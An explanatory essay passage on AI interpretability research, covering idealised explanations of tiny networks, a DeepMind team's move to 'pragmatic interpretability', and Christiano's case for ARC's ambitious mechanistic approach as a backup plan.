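Scientists often rely on explanations they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. It works well for air at room temperature and badly for a gas that is about to condense. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate simplification an idealisation. Páez compares simplified AI models to idealisations. The comparison is a good one if, as with any surrogate model, people know roughly where the simplification fails, and if the error doesn't matter for their purpose.

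"The network attends to the largest number and copies it" is an idealisation that passes this test. It ignores the small effect of a number's position in the list. When Gross and colleagues removed position's effect on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The statement can also fail for very small numbers, because the networks reliably copy only numbers above about 6. That matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one random list in 7,000. Anyone using the network on lists of small numbers would need a better explanation.

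The researchers could measure these errors because they could test every list. Nobody can test every input to a language model, so users of a simplified explanation have to estimate its error from the cases they thought to test. That estimate may be good enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a rare disaster, because the detail the explanation leaves out could be the one that causes it.

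### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers who study the internals of models disagree in a similar way. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, previously its leading approach. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the team found the results disappointing, and a simple baseline did better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

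Later that year, the team described a broader move towards "pragmatic interpretability". Its researchers would choose problems that matter for safety and judge their methods by results on measurable tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. A method that reliably detects harmful requests is useful whether or not anyone can explain the rest of the model. Researchers can also see quickly when a method fails on a measurable task, whereas they can spend years collecting plausible circuits without finding out whether the circuits are useful.

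ARC released its tiny networks after this debate, as a test for those who still want full understanding. It partly shares the pragmatists' dissatisfaction. It thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", because it wants an algorithm to produce the explanations.

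Christiano's 2026 essay *Returning to ARC* makes a fuller case for ambition. We can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem, but we can't deduce that rate from how the model works. Christiano argues that without knowing why a network succeeds, people can't tell which changes in its inputs would make it fail.

The essay estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, interpretability that only detects a problem might not help much, because developers might have no good way to fix it. Christiano hopes full explanations would let developers predict how a model will behave in new situations and use those predictions to train it differently.

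This hope depends on two assumptions. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians' success in explaining the patterns they discover gives the second assumption some support, but Christiano still considers it less likely than not.

Christiano therefore presents ARC's work as a backup plan and thinks many people should continue with more practical research. The choice between the two depends on how likely one thinks the most important failures are to escape every practical test. *Returning to ARC* says that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within six to twelve months.
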